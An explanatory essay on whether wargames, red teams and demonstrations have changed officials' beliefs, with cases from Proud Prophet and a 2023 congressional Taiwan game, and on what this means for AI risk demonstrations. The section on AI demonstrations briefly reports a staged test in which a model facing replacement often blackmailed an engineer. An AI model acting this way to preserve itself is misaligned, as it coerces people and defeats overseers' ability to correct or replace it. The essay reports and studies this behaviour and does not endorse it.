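# When simulation exercises have changed high-stakes policy beliefs, and what that implies for AI risk demonstrations

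## What wargames, red teams and demonstrations are

A simulation exercise is an organised rehearsal of a hypothetical crisis. Governments and armed forces run them because some events are too rare or too dangerous to learn from directly. McHugh (1966) observed in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a textbook for the US Naval War College, that military officers, unlike other professionals, can practise their profession only when there is a war. A simulation lets them make and correct mistakes without suffering the real consequences. Civilian leaders are in much the same position, since almost nobody who would have to manage a nuclear crisis or a smallpox epidemic has managed one before.

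Simulation exercises include wargames, tabletop exercises, command-post exercises and red-team attacks, and people use these names loosely. NATO acknowledges in its wargaming handbook that wargaming, scenario-based discussion and red teaming overlap somewhat. The differences still matter because they affect what a participant can reasonably conclude afterwards.

### Wargames

In 1824, Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian Guard Artillery devised what McHugh counts as the first wargame. He disliked the name because it suggested a pastime, but kept it because he could not think of a better one.

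*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) gives a modern definition of a wargame with four parts: human players, a scenario that immerses them in an imagined situation, rules that limit what they can do, and consequences within the game that they have to deal with. *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022) points out that this separates wargames from computer simulations, military exercises, brainstorming sessions and survey experiments. A survey respondent picks an option in a crisis and moves on, whereas a player who picks the same option has to face the other side's reply. The definition doesn't require a war, so a game about a natural disaster or a trade problem would qualify.

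Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote the definition with two others, found it too neat once she began collecting old games for an archive at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The collection included strategy discussions around a table, board games about campaign tactics, video games, and military exercises that included a game. She called the definition "beautiful" but said it in no way matched how people had used the word. She now uses the strict version when designing games and a looser one when collecting them.

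That seems a sensible compromise for an archivist. It is less useful to anyone trying to work out whether "a wargame" changed a leader's mind, because a player who made a decision and watched it go wrong had a different experience from one who sat through a discussion.

### How a political-military game works

In a political-military game, the players stand in for governments, and diplomacy and public opinion count for as much as the fighting. Social scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, pioneered these games, and Lincoln Bloomfield and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed them from 1958. *The Pioneering Role of CIS in American War Gaming*, an article by Reid Pauly cited in Hanfling's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT*, credits the modern method largely to Bloomfield's circle at MIT's Center for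 International Studies. During the 1960s the Joint War Games Agency, an office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ran similar games in the Pentagon. Its procedure, as McHugh describes it, went roughly as follows.

The agency's staff first wrote a scenario paper, with help from interested departments, that set out a plausible chain of events ending in a crisis. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) gives a good idea of what such a paper involved. For a game in September 1960, Bloomfield's players received a ten-page description of the world one year later and background on an underdeveloped country with a pro-Western government. The crisis was a revolt that the Soviet Union had already decided to back, and the players learned its details only on the first morning. The Pentagon sometimes prepared more material. Before one game in its SIGMA series on South-East Asia, the agency published a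 separate volume of facts, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*.

The players then split into teams, typically a Blue team for the United States and a Red team for the adversary. McHugh gives the usual team size as five or six players, though the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* records three teams of about fifteen. Very senior people could not spare a week, so the agency had colonels, brigadier generals and civilian officials argue through the options at length, then take their recommendations to a more senior group that met briefly. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that in the 1964 SIGMA games this senior group included the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

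Each team wrote down its move and handed it to the control team, the umpires who run a game and decide the results. At MIT the Red team typed its messages on red paper, the Blue team used blue, and the umpires used white. The teams had no direct contact with each other, and Bloomfield thought the misunderstandings this produced were among the most intriguing results of the game.

The control team then decided what had happened. In the SIGMA games this meant deciding how much damage a bombing campaign had done, how the American public had reacted, and whether it had changed anything for the government in Hanoi. There was no formula for most of this. The archive's entry for the April 1964 game describes it as having "free adjudication", meaning that the control team relied on its own judgement. The control team also supplied intelligence reports and played the rest of the world. It then wrote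 a new situation and gave it to the teams, and the next move began.

These games had few moves. Bloomfield's had four over three days, SIGMA I-64 had two over four days, and the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* lists three in a working week. A player therefore made only a few big decisions, and a single questionable ruling by the umpires could affect everything that followed.

The debrief, or critique, came last. The teams learned what their opponents had been thinking, and the participants argued about what the game meant. After SIGMA II-65, senior officials watched and discussed a video summary, so the game also reached people who had not played. Bloomfield's debrief took most of a Saturday morning, and many of his players wanted longer. He considered it one of the most valuable parts of the exercise and noted that it also served as "collective catharsis" after a sometimes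 traumatic few days.

The format has been used for decades. The Pentagon used it in 1967 for two games on anti-ballistic missiles, which the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report* documents. The most famous later example is Proud Prophet, a 1983 game about nuclear war. A recent one is Crisis 2030, from the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games*. In 2025, 30 participants played it over two days in four teams, one of which represented private companies.

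### Tabletop exercises, command-post exercises and red teams

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which organisers reveal a scripted scenario one development at a time and ask participants how they would respond. The best-known example is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. A tabletop is cheaper and quicker than a full wargame and can be just as gripping, but the participants' decisions usually don't affect whether or when the disaster happens.

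In a command-post exercise, commanders and their staffs work through a crisis using their real procedures and communications, while most or all of the troops are imaginary. The purpose is mainly practice. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* cites the Naval War College's definition of an exercise as an activity for rehearsing specific procedures with actual forces or assigned staff. Such an exercise can reveal that a message takes six hours to reach the person who needs it, but it is less suited to finding out whether that person would order an attack.

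A red team is a group assigned to act as the adversary. In a wargame, it plays the other side. A red team can also attack a real system with its owner's permission, as National Security Agency hackers did to the US military's networks in the exercise Eligible Receiver 97. No umpire has to judge whether such an attack would have worked, because the team actually tries to get in. Someone still has to estimate how much harm a real enemy could have done with that access.

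Unlike wargames and red teams, a demonstration has an audience instead of players. The people watching make no decisions and suffer no consequences. They can learn that something is possible, which may be all they need, but they learn very little about how they would behave in a crisis.

### Free play, scripts and sponsors

In free play, "the game goes where the participants take it," as Benjamin Harris of MIT's wargaming group puts it in Hanfling's article. This is attractive because the result can surprise the people who designed the game. Bloomfield insisted that if the planners substituted their own ideas about strategy for the players' spontaneous choices, the game would suffer from the same conventional thinking it was meant to escape.

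His own umpires fell somewhat short of this standard. The 1960 game was meant to examine the use of force, but both teams kept avoiding a military confrontation. So the umpires moved the clock forward thirty days overnight and told both sides that their positions would erode unacceptably unless they seriously considered sending in troops. One umpire later said that they had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it. That may be right, but anyone who read only that the game had ended in hostilities could easily draw the wrong lesson about how readily the two governments would fight.

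The people running a game commonly steer its outcome, and most games fall somewhere between free play and a script. McHugh notes that in some games the director may overrule the umpires or add new forces partway through. Tecott warns that umpires often work in a hurry and out of sight, with goals of their own, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without acknowledging their "thumb on the scale".

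The notorious case is Millennium Challenge, a very large American exercise in 2002. After the red team sank the Blue fleet, the control team restored the fleet several times, each time removing some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could compete. Restoring the fleet had a practical purpose, since live exercises elsewhere depended on it being afloat. According to War on the Rocks, the control team promised that the analysis would record the earlier results, but the analysis left them out.

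The sponsor's aims help to explain this. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise to try out its own concept of "rapid decisive operations". *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002) quotes the official directive, in which the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" that concept. Those two aims are hard to combine, because an honest assessment has to allow for failure and a failed demonstration embarrasses the sponsor.

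Sponsors also influence what the written record includes. The reports of the 1960s drew on stenographers' verbatim notes, so a reader can follow the arguments and sense the players' frustration. Most modern after-action reports, the official accounts of an exercise and its lessons, are polished summaries without the raw record. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the report of a sponsored game is "written for the sponsor's eyes", and that embarrassing remarks probably won't be included. She attributes the thinner record to the loss of the stenographers and to players' regret at their own candour, more than to secrecy.

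Regnier goes further in *Preparing for War*, arguing that a game's storyline and design can themselves legitimise the use of force. Her example is RAND's 2014–15 game about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, and NATO's later decision to station troops there and in Poland. Even if she is only partly right, historians face a difficulty, because if a sponsor wanted a particular conclusion before the game, its adoption afterwards is weak evidence that the game persuaded anyone.

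### Three kinds of AI risk demonstration

Researchers and companies now use similar methods to show decision-makers the dangers of artificial intelligence. "AI risk demonstration" here covers three things.

A capability demonstration shows an audience that an AI system can do something dangerous. It is the kind of demonstration most similar to a red-team attack on a live network. The main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried officials in Washington in 2026.

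A staged-behaviour test puts an AI system in an invented situation to see whether it will misbehave. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often blackmailed the engineer.

In a role-played AI crisis, people act out an emergency involving AI. In a game that Schneider's team has run with about 300 participants so far, players decide how to use an AI-enabled weapon during a confrontation between the United States and China, and then how to respond when it fails. Because the designers decide that the weapon will fail, the game provides evidence about how people behave but not about how reliable the weapon is.

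### The question of influence

According to the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), wargames have a long history of influencing policy. Barringer and Whaley's *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (1965) received responses from 82 of the 148 people who had taken part in MIT's games. Nearly two thirds of the respondents described their involvement as intense or extreme, and about 70% said they had learned something.

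But the survey came from the same MIT centre that ran the games, a risk of bias that Bloomfield acknowledged in the preface, and Barringer and Whaley said they were not tracing cause and effect. They thought the games mostly made players more aware of things they already knew. They also took fourteen situations from past games and asked what the United States would probably do and what would happen. People who had played the relevant game gave much the same answers as people who hadn't. Barringer and Whaley found this reassuring, because critics had feared that gaming would narrow a planner's imagination. It is also what one would expect if the games had hardly changed players' expectations.

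So an exercise can be vivid, and its players can feel that they learned from it, with little sign that their beliefs changed. Which of these exercises and demonstrations, if any, have changed what powerful people believe?

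## What counts as a changed belief

When people say that a wargame changed a leader's mind, they may mean that the leader now believes something different, is surer of an existing belief, thinks about it more often, or is readier to act on it. Sometimes they mean only that the government's policy changed afterwards. An exercise can affect any one of these without affecting the others.

### Five things that can change

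An official whose job includes the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might believe there is a 20% chance of one in the next five years. That estimate is her belief about the facts. Her confidence is how firmly she holds it. A specialist who has studied the question for a decade and a newcomer who is guessing can both say 20%, but one good briefing might move the newcomer to 40% and leave the specialist at 20%. Her attention is how much of her week she spends on Taiwan. Her willingness to act is how much money, time and goodwill she would give up to reduce the risk. Policy is what the government does, which depends on many people besides her.

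A belief change is a change in what someone thinks is true or in how sure they are of it. This is close to the political scientist Jack Levy's definition of learning, which War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* applies to a nuclear wargame. Levy counts any change in a person's beliefs or confidence in them, and any new belief, skill or procedure, if it results from "the observation and interpretation of experience". By this definition, an official who leaves a game surer of what she already thought has learned something. *Policy learning and policy change* (Moyson, Scholten and Weible, 2017) also includes both the strengthening and the revision of beliefs.

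A changed belief counts even if the new belief is wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguished five ways foreign policy scholars use the word "learning", some of them incompatible, and one of them requires learning to make policy more efficient. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, left success out of the definition because leaders who learn the wrong lesson also change policy. That seems the right choice for wargames, since a badly umpired game can change a mind as thoroughly as a good one.

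Officials' willingness to act on a risk can easily diverge from their beliefs about it. War Room, which the US Army War College publishes, points out that officials may neglect a future catastrophe because the burden of preparing for it outweighs the benefit to them within their own time horizon. It proposes a game for the official's trusted staff, in which the Red team plays the people who could damage the official for failing to act. Such a game might work very well, but it would do so by changing what the staff think will happen to their boss, and their estimate of the catastrophe itself could stay the same.

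Individuals can also change their beliefs without changing what their government does. A player's new belief changes an organisation only if somebody with authority changes its routines, and subordinates may keep quiet. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's explanation that the US government failed to learn from the botched Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 because subordinates put themselves at risk by telling the truth.

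Policy can also change when no belief has. In *Wargaming*, the Hoover Institution's short film about its archive, Jacquelyn Schneider calls what happens during play the "inner game" and calls the reason for commissioning the exercise, along with whatever it went on to influence, the "outer game". Her example is a Berlin game held at Camp David in September 1961, weeks after the Berlin Wall went up. The inner game ended near the status quo, with some conventional fighting and no nuclear war, and both sides thought they had won. The outer game includes the real crisis that prompted the exercise and the players' later statements that they drew on it during the Cuban missile crisis. A historian would need evidence from outside the exercise to confirm those statements, because even a complete transcript of the inner game could not.

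### Five tests for a claim of influence

Five tests help to separate a real change of belief from a good story about one.

1. The person's earlier view is on record. Without it, nobody can tell a change from a view that the person held all along.
2. The change has a date, or at least falls between two dates, with the exercise in between.
3. Somebody other than the organiser reports it.
4. Whoever makes the claim has weighed the rival causes, such as a real crisis, new intelligence, an election or a budget fight.
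5. The person's later conduct fits the new belief, preferably at some cost to them.

The early record matters because memory is less reliable. *From Prediction to Learning* (Herrmann and Choi, 2007) describes how experts on international politics become overconfident in hindsight and end up unable to see past their preconceptions. An official who recalls twenty years later that a game shocked her may be right, but her memory of it may also have changed.

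Organisers are doubtful witnesses for the more obvious reason that they have a stake in the exercise. According to PolicyEd, a Hoover Institution education site, games can be so influential that organisations have changed the rules to get a result and leaked the results that helped their cause. Even honest organisers have usually spent months on the exercise and may want it to have worked. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games played between 2020 and 2024, includes the question of how the facilitators' own views of AI's future evolved. That is reasonable to ask people who have watched many games, but their answers are weak evidence about the players.

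Few historical cases will pass all five tests, since leaders rarely write down their probabilities. A claim that fails one test may still be true. A claim is weakest when its only support is that later policy fits it, because governments change policy for many reasons.

### How far an exercise should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence ought to change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, one chance that the claim is true against nine that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

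odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose two officials watch the same game, in which a small clash between nuclear powers ends in a nuclear exchange. Before the game, both put a 10% probability on the claim that most such clashes would get out of control. The first official trusts the control team. She thinks the game had a 90% chance of ending this way if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so her likelihood ratio is 9. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%.

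The second official saw everything she saw, and he also noticed the umpires hurrying the crisis along. He agrees that the game had a 90% chance of ending this way if the claim is true, but he thinks it had a 75% chance even if the claim is false. His likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2. His odds become 1.2 to 9, so his probability rises only from 10% to about 12%.

The two officials disagree about what the game's umpires would have done if the claim were false. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and both may be honest. People who watch an AI system misbehave in an invented scenario disagree in much the same way. More games would change the second official's belief only slowly. He would need about twelve, each with a ratio of 1.2, to move as far as she did after one. Those games would also have to be independent of each other, and games by the same designers are not.

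The starting point matters too. An official who is already at 90% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 goes to about 99%. Under the rule, that update is as strong as going from 10% to 50%, but a colleague would probably notice no difference.

If the scenario states that an event happens, its occurrence in the game is not evidence about how likely it is in reality (the likelihood ratio is 1). Players who spend a day responding to a scripted invasion learn nothing from the script about whether there will be one, though they may learn something about what would follow.

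Real officials don't do this arithmetic. Levy observed that lessons from experience often affect policy far more than the standard rules of evidence would justify. He also saw a conceptual difficulty with Bayesian learning, because the new probability follows directly from the evidence and the thinker's own mind plays no separate part. In the example, though, the likelihood ratio includes the thinker's interpretation, where people can at least argue about it. Herrmann and Choi did something similar when they turned experts' narrative theories about Korea into networks of explicit probabilities. Their results suggest that this can open minds and lead to more appropriate updating.

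### What surveys have found

The 1964 MIT survey is the best early attempt to find out how games affected their players, many of whom were serving officers and officials. Barringer and Whaley questioned the players only once, in some cases six years after they had played, and had no record of what they thought beforehand. The answers concern usefulness and attention more than belief. Of the 34 respondents who worked on policy planning, 19 could cite a case in which their gaming experience had practical value. Of the 25 people interviewed in person, 18 recalled learning something striking about policy, but only ten had given the game's policy problems any further thought.

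The forecasting questions came closer. Players and non-players gave similar answers overall, but they differed on some individual games. In a game about a revolt in Iran, American and Soviet forces both intervened directly. All eight respondents who had played it said this was unlikely in reality, whereas 12 of the 60 others thought it likely. In a game about Angola, civil war set off a chain of conflicts across Black Africa. All eight of its players expected that to happen in reality, compared with 34 of the 62 others.

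With groups this small and fourteen questions to choose from, the Angola result could easily be luck. But the Iran result shows that people can experience an outcome in a game and still not expect it in the real world. One possible reason is that they could see the control team steering the game. When asked what had been unreal about their games, just over half of those who answered named this steering.

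In a proper before-and-after study, participants answer the same questions before and after the exercise. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports such a study of World Climate, a role-play lasting between an hour and a half and three hours. Participants act as delegates to UN climate talks and pledge cuts in emissions, and a computer model immediately calculates how much warming their pledges would allow. In the organisers' experience, the first-round pledges always fall short of keeping warming under 2 °C, so the delegates have to negotiate again.

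The study covered 39 sessions with 2,042 participants, mostly in schools and universities, and 42% of the participants completed usable questionnaires both before and after. The proportion who attributed climate change to human activity rose from 74% to 85%, and the proportion who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33% to 50%. Feelings of urgency increased by 0.38 of a standard deviation and the intention to act by 0.28, both fairly small effects. About 44% of the participants had to attend as part of an unrelated course, and they gained about as much as the volunteers, so the results don't just reflect the volunteers' enthusiasm.

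Two of the findings bear directly on powerful people. First, participants whose sense of urgency or hope increased also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but gains in knowledge had no such association. Second, on a scale from zero to one, average urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 among the third of participants who started with the lowest urgency, but went from 0.88 to 0.87 among the highest third. Part of this contrast is probably a statistical artefact, since people who give extreme answers once tend to drift back towards the average. Scores that start at 0.88 also cannot rise far. But if the officials who attend exercises are usually those who already take the danger seriously, a typical exercise has little room to change their view of it.

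Rooney-Varga and colleagues' study of World Climate had no control group, so a lecture of the same length might have worked as well. The first questionnaire may also have prompted participants to pay attention to the topics the second would cover. The researchers asked participants within days of the session what they intended to do, but did not follow up to see whether they did it.

A more recent study covers a talk rather than an exercise, but unusually, it measures probability and confidence separately. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people, from an audience of about 180, gave before and after the talk.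 The average probability they gave to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

Most people didn't change their probabilities. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised theirs and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Ten experts are too few to show much, but their result is consistent with what happened to the already worried participants in World Climate. This study also had no control group, the speaker helped to write it, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree.

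Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning that the 35 changed answers were 3,734 times more likely if upward shifts were as common as the data show than if upward and downward shifts were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the audience moved, but it has no bearing on whether the audience was right to move. A skilled speaker for the opposite view might have produced a ratio just as large.

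Comparable measurements of senior officials are hard to find. For them, the evidence is mostly statements, dates and votes.

### The House plays a war over Taiwan

One recent case has plenty of all three. On the evening of 19 April 2023, members of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party gathered around maps on Capitol Hill and played the role of advisers to the US president during a war. *US Congress goes to “war” over Taiwan* (Stallard, 2023) describes the scenario, which began with intelligence that Taiwan's president was preparing to declare independence. Xi Jinping then ordered his forces to seize the island. The members played for more than two hours and worked through the first month of fighting, according to *US Congress Wargames Maritime Invasion Of Taiwan* (Edgerton, 2023).

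*Congress Simulates Attack on Taiwan by Chinese Communist Party* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) describes a war game in which China struck American positions in Okinawa and Guam before the invasion, and the American side sank 80 Chinese ships in the strait in six days. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had suggested adding an economic side to the game.

Five weeks later the House Select Committee on the CCP overwhelmingly adopted proposals called "Ten for Taiwan". They included more joint training, better protection for bases, faster weapons deliveries to the island and higher American arms production, according to *More Joint Training and Better Base Protection* (2023). Members hoped to put some of the proposals into the annual defence bill, and several members, including the chairman, Mike Gallagher, also sat on the committee that would debate it. The Select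 Committee itself linked the proposals to the earlier wargame, which it said had "showcased the horrifying costs of a deterrence failure".

Gallagher's recorded views from before the game hardly differ from his later ones, although the sequence of events alone would make the game look like a success. In his opening speech, published in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairman Gallagher's Remarks During a Wargame Exercise* (2023), he said that Xi was open about his intention to take Taiwan, by war if necessary, and that China's military had been preparing to invade. He had played another Taiwan game with House Republicans the month before. The Spectator's *A Chinese wargame in the halls of Congress* notes that he predicted a "sobering" game before it began. Afterwards he said that the United States was well within the "window of maximum danger" and should arm Taiwan "to the teeth".

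The game could not have given Gallagher any evidence about the likelihood of an invasion, because the scenario assumed one. It could have taught the players something about what a war would be like. The Hill's *‘Resupply is not an option’* reported their conclusion that the United States had to stock Taiwan with weapons faster, before an attack. Gallagher also spoke of "disastrous economic consequences" for the world. Two hours of play might change beliefs like these, although the evidence is only as good as the designers' assumptions about missiles, ships and markets. Nobody recorded whether any member had previously thought that Taiwan could be resupplied during a war.

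There were several possible causes besides the wargame. American officials had warned before the game that China could invade as early as 2027. *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi lead committee members in wargame on CCP invasion of Taiwan*, a press release carried by WisPolitics, shows Gallagher already looking ahead to the committee's policy recommendations, so these were coming in some form anyway. At least one recommendation had an older origin that didn't depend on the wargame. The previous year's defence bill had required a joint headquarters in the region, and the committee complained that the Pentagon was treating a two-star command focused on Guam as good enough.

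The outside accounts are also weak evidence of a changed belief. Reporters described the event and quoted the members, but the members' own committee had staged it, and no member indicated in a published statement that they used to think otherwise. Their later conduct fits equally well whether the game persuaded them or they were already persuaded before it began.

There is no good evidence that players who were already worried about an invasion changed their minds about it. The game probably made them pay more attention to stockpiles and gave them a shared experience to cite when arguing for the proposals. It may also have made some of them more confident, which would count as learning under Levy's definition, and a member less committed than Gallagher could have changed their views more without saying so in public. Anonymous questionnaires before and after the game would have settled most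 of these questions.

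## Leaders who played through a nuclear war

Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 American wargame, probably has the strongest reputation of any exercise for changing a government's thinking about nuclear war. It simulated a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. The US secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, made the main American decisions themselves, though few of the other players knew this. Unlike most members of Congress who play wargames about Taiwan, they could change the war plans if the game changed their minds.

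### Proud Prophet

The idea came from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had run crisis games at RAND and for the Kennedy administration. In November 1981 he met Weinberger and Vessey's predecessor, General David Jones, to discuss a game that would test the existing war plans under the stress of a crisis, with the secretary and the chairman personally involved. Schelling told Weinberger he thought senior officials were quite unprepared for the decisions they would have to make in a nuclear war. Weinberger agreed to play but wanted his part kept secret. According to War Room, he worried that the others would behave differently if they knew, and that a leak would reach the Soviets when tensions were already high.

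Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who ran a small strategy office for Weinberger at the National Defense University, arranged the secrecy. He stood in for the secretary with the other players, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for the chairman. Each morning Karber went to the Pentagon or telephoned to describe the situation and discuss what to do. Weinberger followed much of the game through these reports, and Karber is one of the two main witnesses to how it affected Weinberger.

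The Hoover Institution's catalogue gives the game a more modest origin, as a large National Defense University wargame into which Karber's office "folded" some issues that interested Weinberger. Both accounts could be true, since people at a big institution and at an ambitious small office may well remember the same project differently. The Hoover Institution also records that Earle Wheeler took part in the SIGMA games on Vietnam, so the common claim that no serving chairman had ever played in a wargame before is wrong.

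Accounts also differ on the dates. War Room says the fighting phase began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days over seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile. Other accounts mention a full day of play on 2 May. The seven weeks probably ran from that session to late June, with the twelve days of continuous play starting on 13 June. Seven weeks from 13 June would end in August, but the Hoover catalogue places the game in June.

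More than 200 people took part, from the armed services, the CIA, the State Department and military commands around the world. Schelling directed the control team. The Blue team followed NATO's real doctrine and a modified version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war. The Red team, made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Within those limits the game was free play, so no script required anyone to use a nuclear weapon.

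The war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible, then took up defensive positions along the whole border. When the invasion came, the line held in the centre and south but started to give way in the north. The Soviets attacked NATO air bases with chemical weapons so that fewer aircraft could take off against their tanks.

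With Soviet troops near Hamburg, Weinberger authorised eleven nuclear artillery shells, each far less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet advance paused, and then Red fired its own nuclear artillery. For a few days both sides confined their strikes to the front line, and it looked as though they might stop there. But the exchanges spread along the front and then to ports, bridges and air bases behind it, with larger warheads each time. Both teams used a simulated hotline to explain that their strikes were limited, but neither believed the other.

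By the fifth day of nuclear fighting, both sides were using large strategic warheads. They aimed at military targets, but the explosions also wrecked nearby cities. The destruction spread from Germany and Poland to France and Britain, and strikes also hit Japan, South Korea, Alaska and Hawaii. NATO's doctrine had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation (raising the violence step by step until the enemy gives up) and general nuclear response. Blue had tried the first two without success. According to War Room, Weinberger then ordered the third, a massive attack on Soviet forces and cities. Paul Bracken, whom Karber had brought in to observe the game and take notes, put the death toll at half a billion in the initial exchanges and at least as many again from radiation and starvation.

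Weinberger could reasonably learn more from the game about his own side than about the Soviets. American planners had assumed that Moscow would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. In the game Moscow refused, but it was played by Americans working from an American reading of Soviet plans. If that reading already made a massive reply likely, Red would have escalated whatever the real Soviet leaders would have done, so its escalation was weak evidence about them, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The American officers on the Blue team did not have to guess at their side's plans. They applied in good faith the doctrine that NATO would really have followed, and ended up in a general nuclear war that nobody had wanted.

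### What the game is said to have ended

According to Bracken and Karber, as reported by War Room, Weinberger and Vessey found that many strategic concepts were irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and rejected them immediately. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The belief that a government could keep a nuclear war limited also weakened. Bracken argues that the experience moderated the Reagan administration's thinking and language about nuclear war. Some accounts add that officials then put their hopes in stronger conventional forces and missile defence.

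The official record offers little to check this against. The Defense Department did not release the after-action report until December 2012, and it redacted the report so heavily that the findings and their real-world implications are missing. The remaining sources are Bracken's book, Karber's interviews, and later writers who depend heavily on both men. Their accounts carry considerable weight because they were there, but they also helped to create or document the game and were describing its effects decades later.

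In a Carnegie Council talk about his book *The Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2012) urged the United States to adopt a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons at once, backed by a guarantee of retaliation against anyone who did use them. That view gives him a reason to remember a game in which first use led to catastrophe, though the game may be why he holds it. He does not campaign for disarmament, which he called the one nuclear future he could not imagine.

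Several of the changes that people attribute to Proud Prophet happened before it. Reagan announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, on 23 March 1983, almost three months before the main play began. He had said in a radio address on 17 April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Weinberger's public language had softened too. In August 1982, after the leak of a planning document that discussed prevailing in a long nuclear war, he wrote to newspaper editors that such a war could have no winners. He may have written that to calm a political row, but it put on record, before the game, the view he supposedly learned from it.

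Later policy also fits poorly with the strong claim that Defense Secretary Weinberger lost all interest in limited nuclear war. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, traces the history of limited nuclear options in *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Presidents had asked for small attack options for years, but the military's versions were so large that Moscow could not have told them from an all-out strike. Usable limited options appeared only in the late 1980s, after Weinberger had insisted on them.

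The United States did not abandon launch on warning. According to the Archive, military planners had treated it as a military matter and made it virtually automatic, even though the president's briefers listed it as one of his choices. Reagan got a true option to launch under attack only later in the decade. That change may have made the system safer, since it gave a civilian the decision.

NATO still rehearsed using nuclear weapons early in a war. In November 1983, less than five months after Proud Prophet, it practiced responding to a Soviet invasion with nuclear strikes on Warsaw Pact capitals, intended to dissuade the invaders, and then with a much larger salvo. NATO plans its exercises long in advance, so this isn't strong evidence about what Weinberger believed that autumn. But the alliance kept the same basic doctrine for the rest of the Cold War.

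In defence of Bracken and Karber, Weinberger might have changed his mind completely and then failed to move a large bureaucracy and fifteen allies. The game could even have led him to insist on smaller options, if he had watched each available step turn out to be too big. But that would be a different lesson from the one Bracken and Karber describe, because it would mean he still hoped to control a nuclear war and wanted better tools for it.

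A more modest claim holds up better. War Room quotes Bracken as saying elsewhere that Weinberger mainly learned that the government was "woefully unprepared" for a crisis, because it did not understand the dynamics. This fits what happened in the game and requires no sudden reversal of policy. Schelling had told Weinberger the same thing before they began, so if Bracken is right, the game probably convinced Weinberger of something he had already heard, which is a real change in belief but a smaller one than the legend suggests.

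The National Security Archive says it is unknown whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on the game. Bracken's wider argument about the administration depends on the players having somehow passed what they learned to the White House, and nobody has yet documented that they did.

### The president watches Ivy League 82

Reagan had already seen a simulated nuclear war by then. Ivy League 82 was a command-post exercise that ran from 1 to 5 March 1982, alongside two others that tested how the presidency and the rest of the government would survive an attack. Reagan observed while William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice-president.

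Reagan's staff thought he needed to be briefed first. Thomas Reed, a national security aide, considered a full briefing on the American and Soviet war plans "absolutely essential" for the safety of the country and of Reagan. Richard Nixon had received his within days of taking office, but Reagan did not get his until 26 February 1982, more than a year into his presidency. Reed's outline for the briefing included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence.

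The outline was wrong about some of Reagan's options. For example, it listed an option to spare particular cities. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, later explained that because of how the planners had defined a city, a strike ordered with that exception would have obliterated the cities anyway. If the briefing followed the outline, Reagan may have come away believing he had more control over a nuclear war than he did.

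The scenario for Ivy League remains classified, but officials leaked a version to the *Wall Street Journal* within weeks. In that version, Soviet forces attacked Americans in South Korea, south-west Asia and Europe, used chemical weapons, and hit a US ship in the Atlantic with a nuclear weapon. The American side responded to the chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day, the Soviet Union launched a 5,000-megaton attack on the United States. The attack killed Rogers in the White House, and Helms, as his successor, ordered the retaliation. According to one unsourced account, the players applauded.

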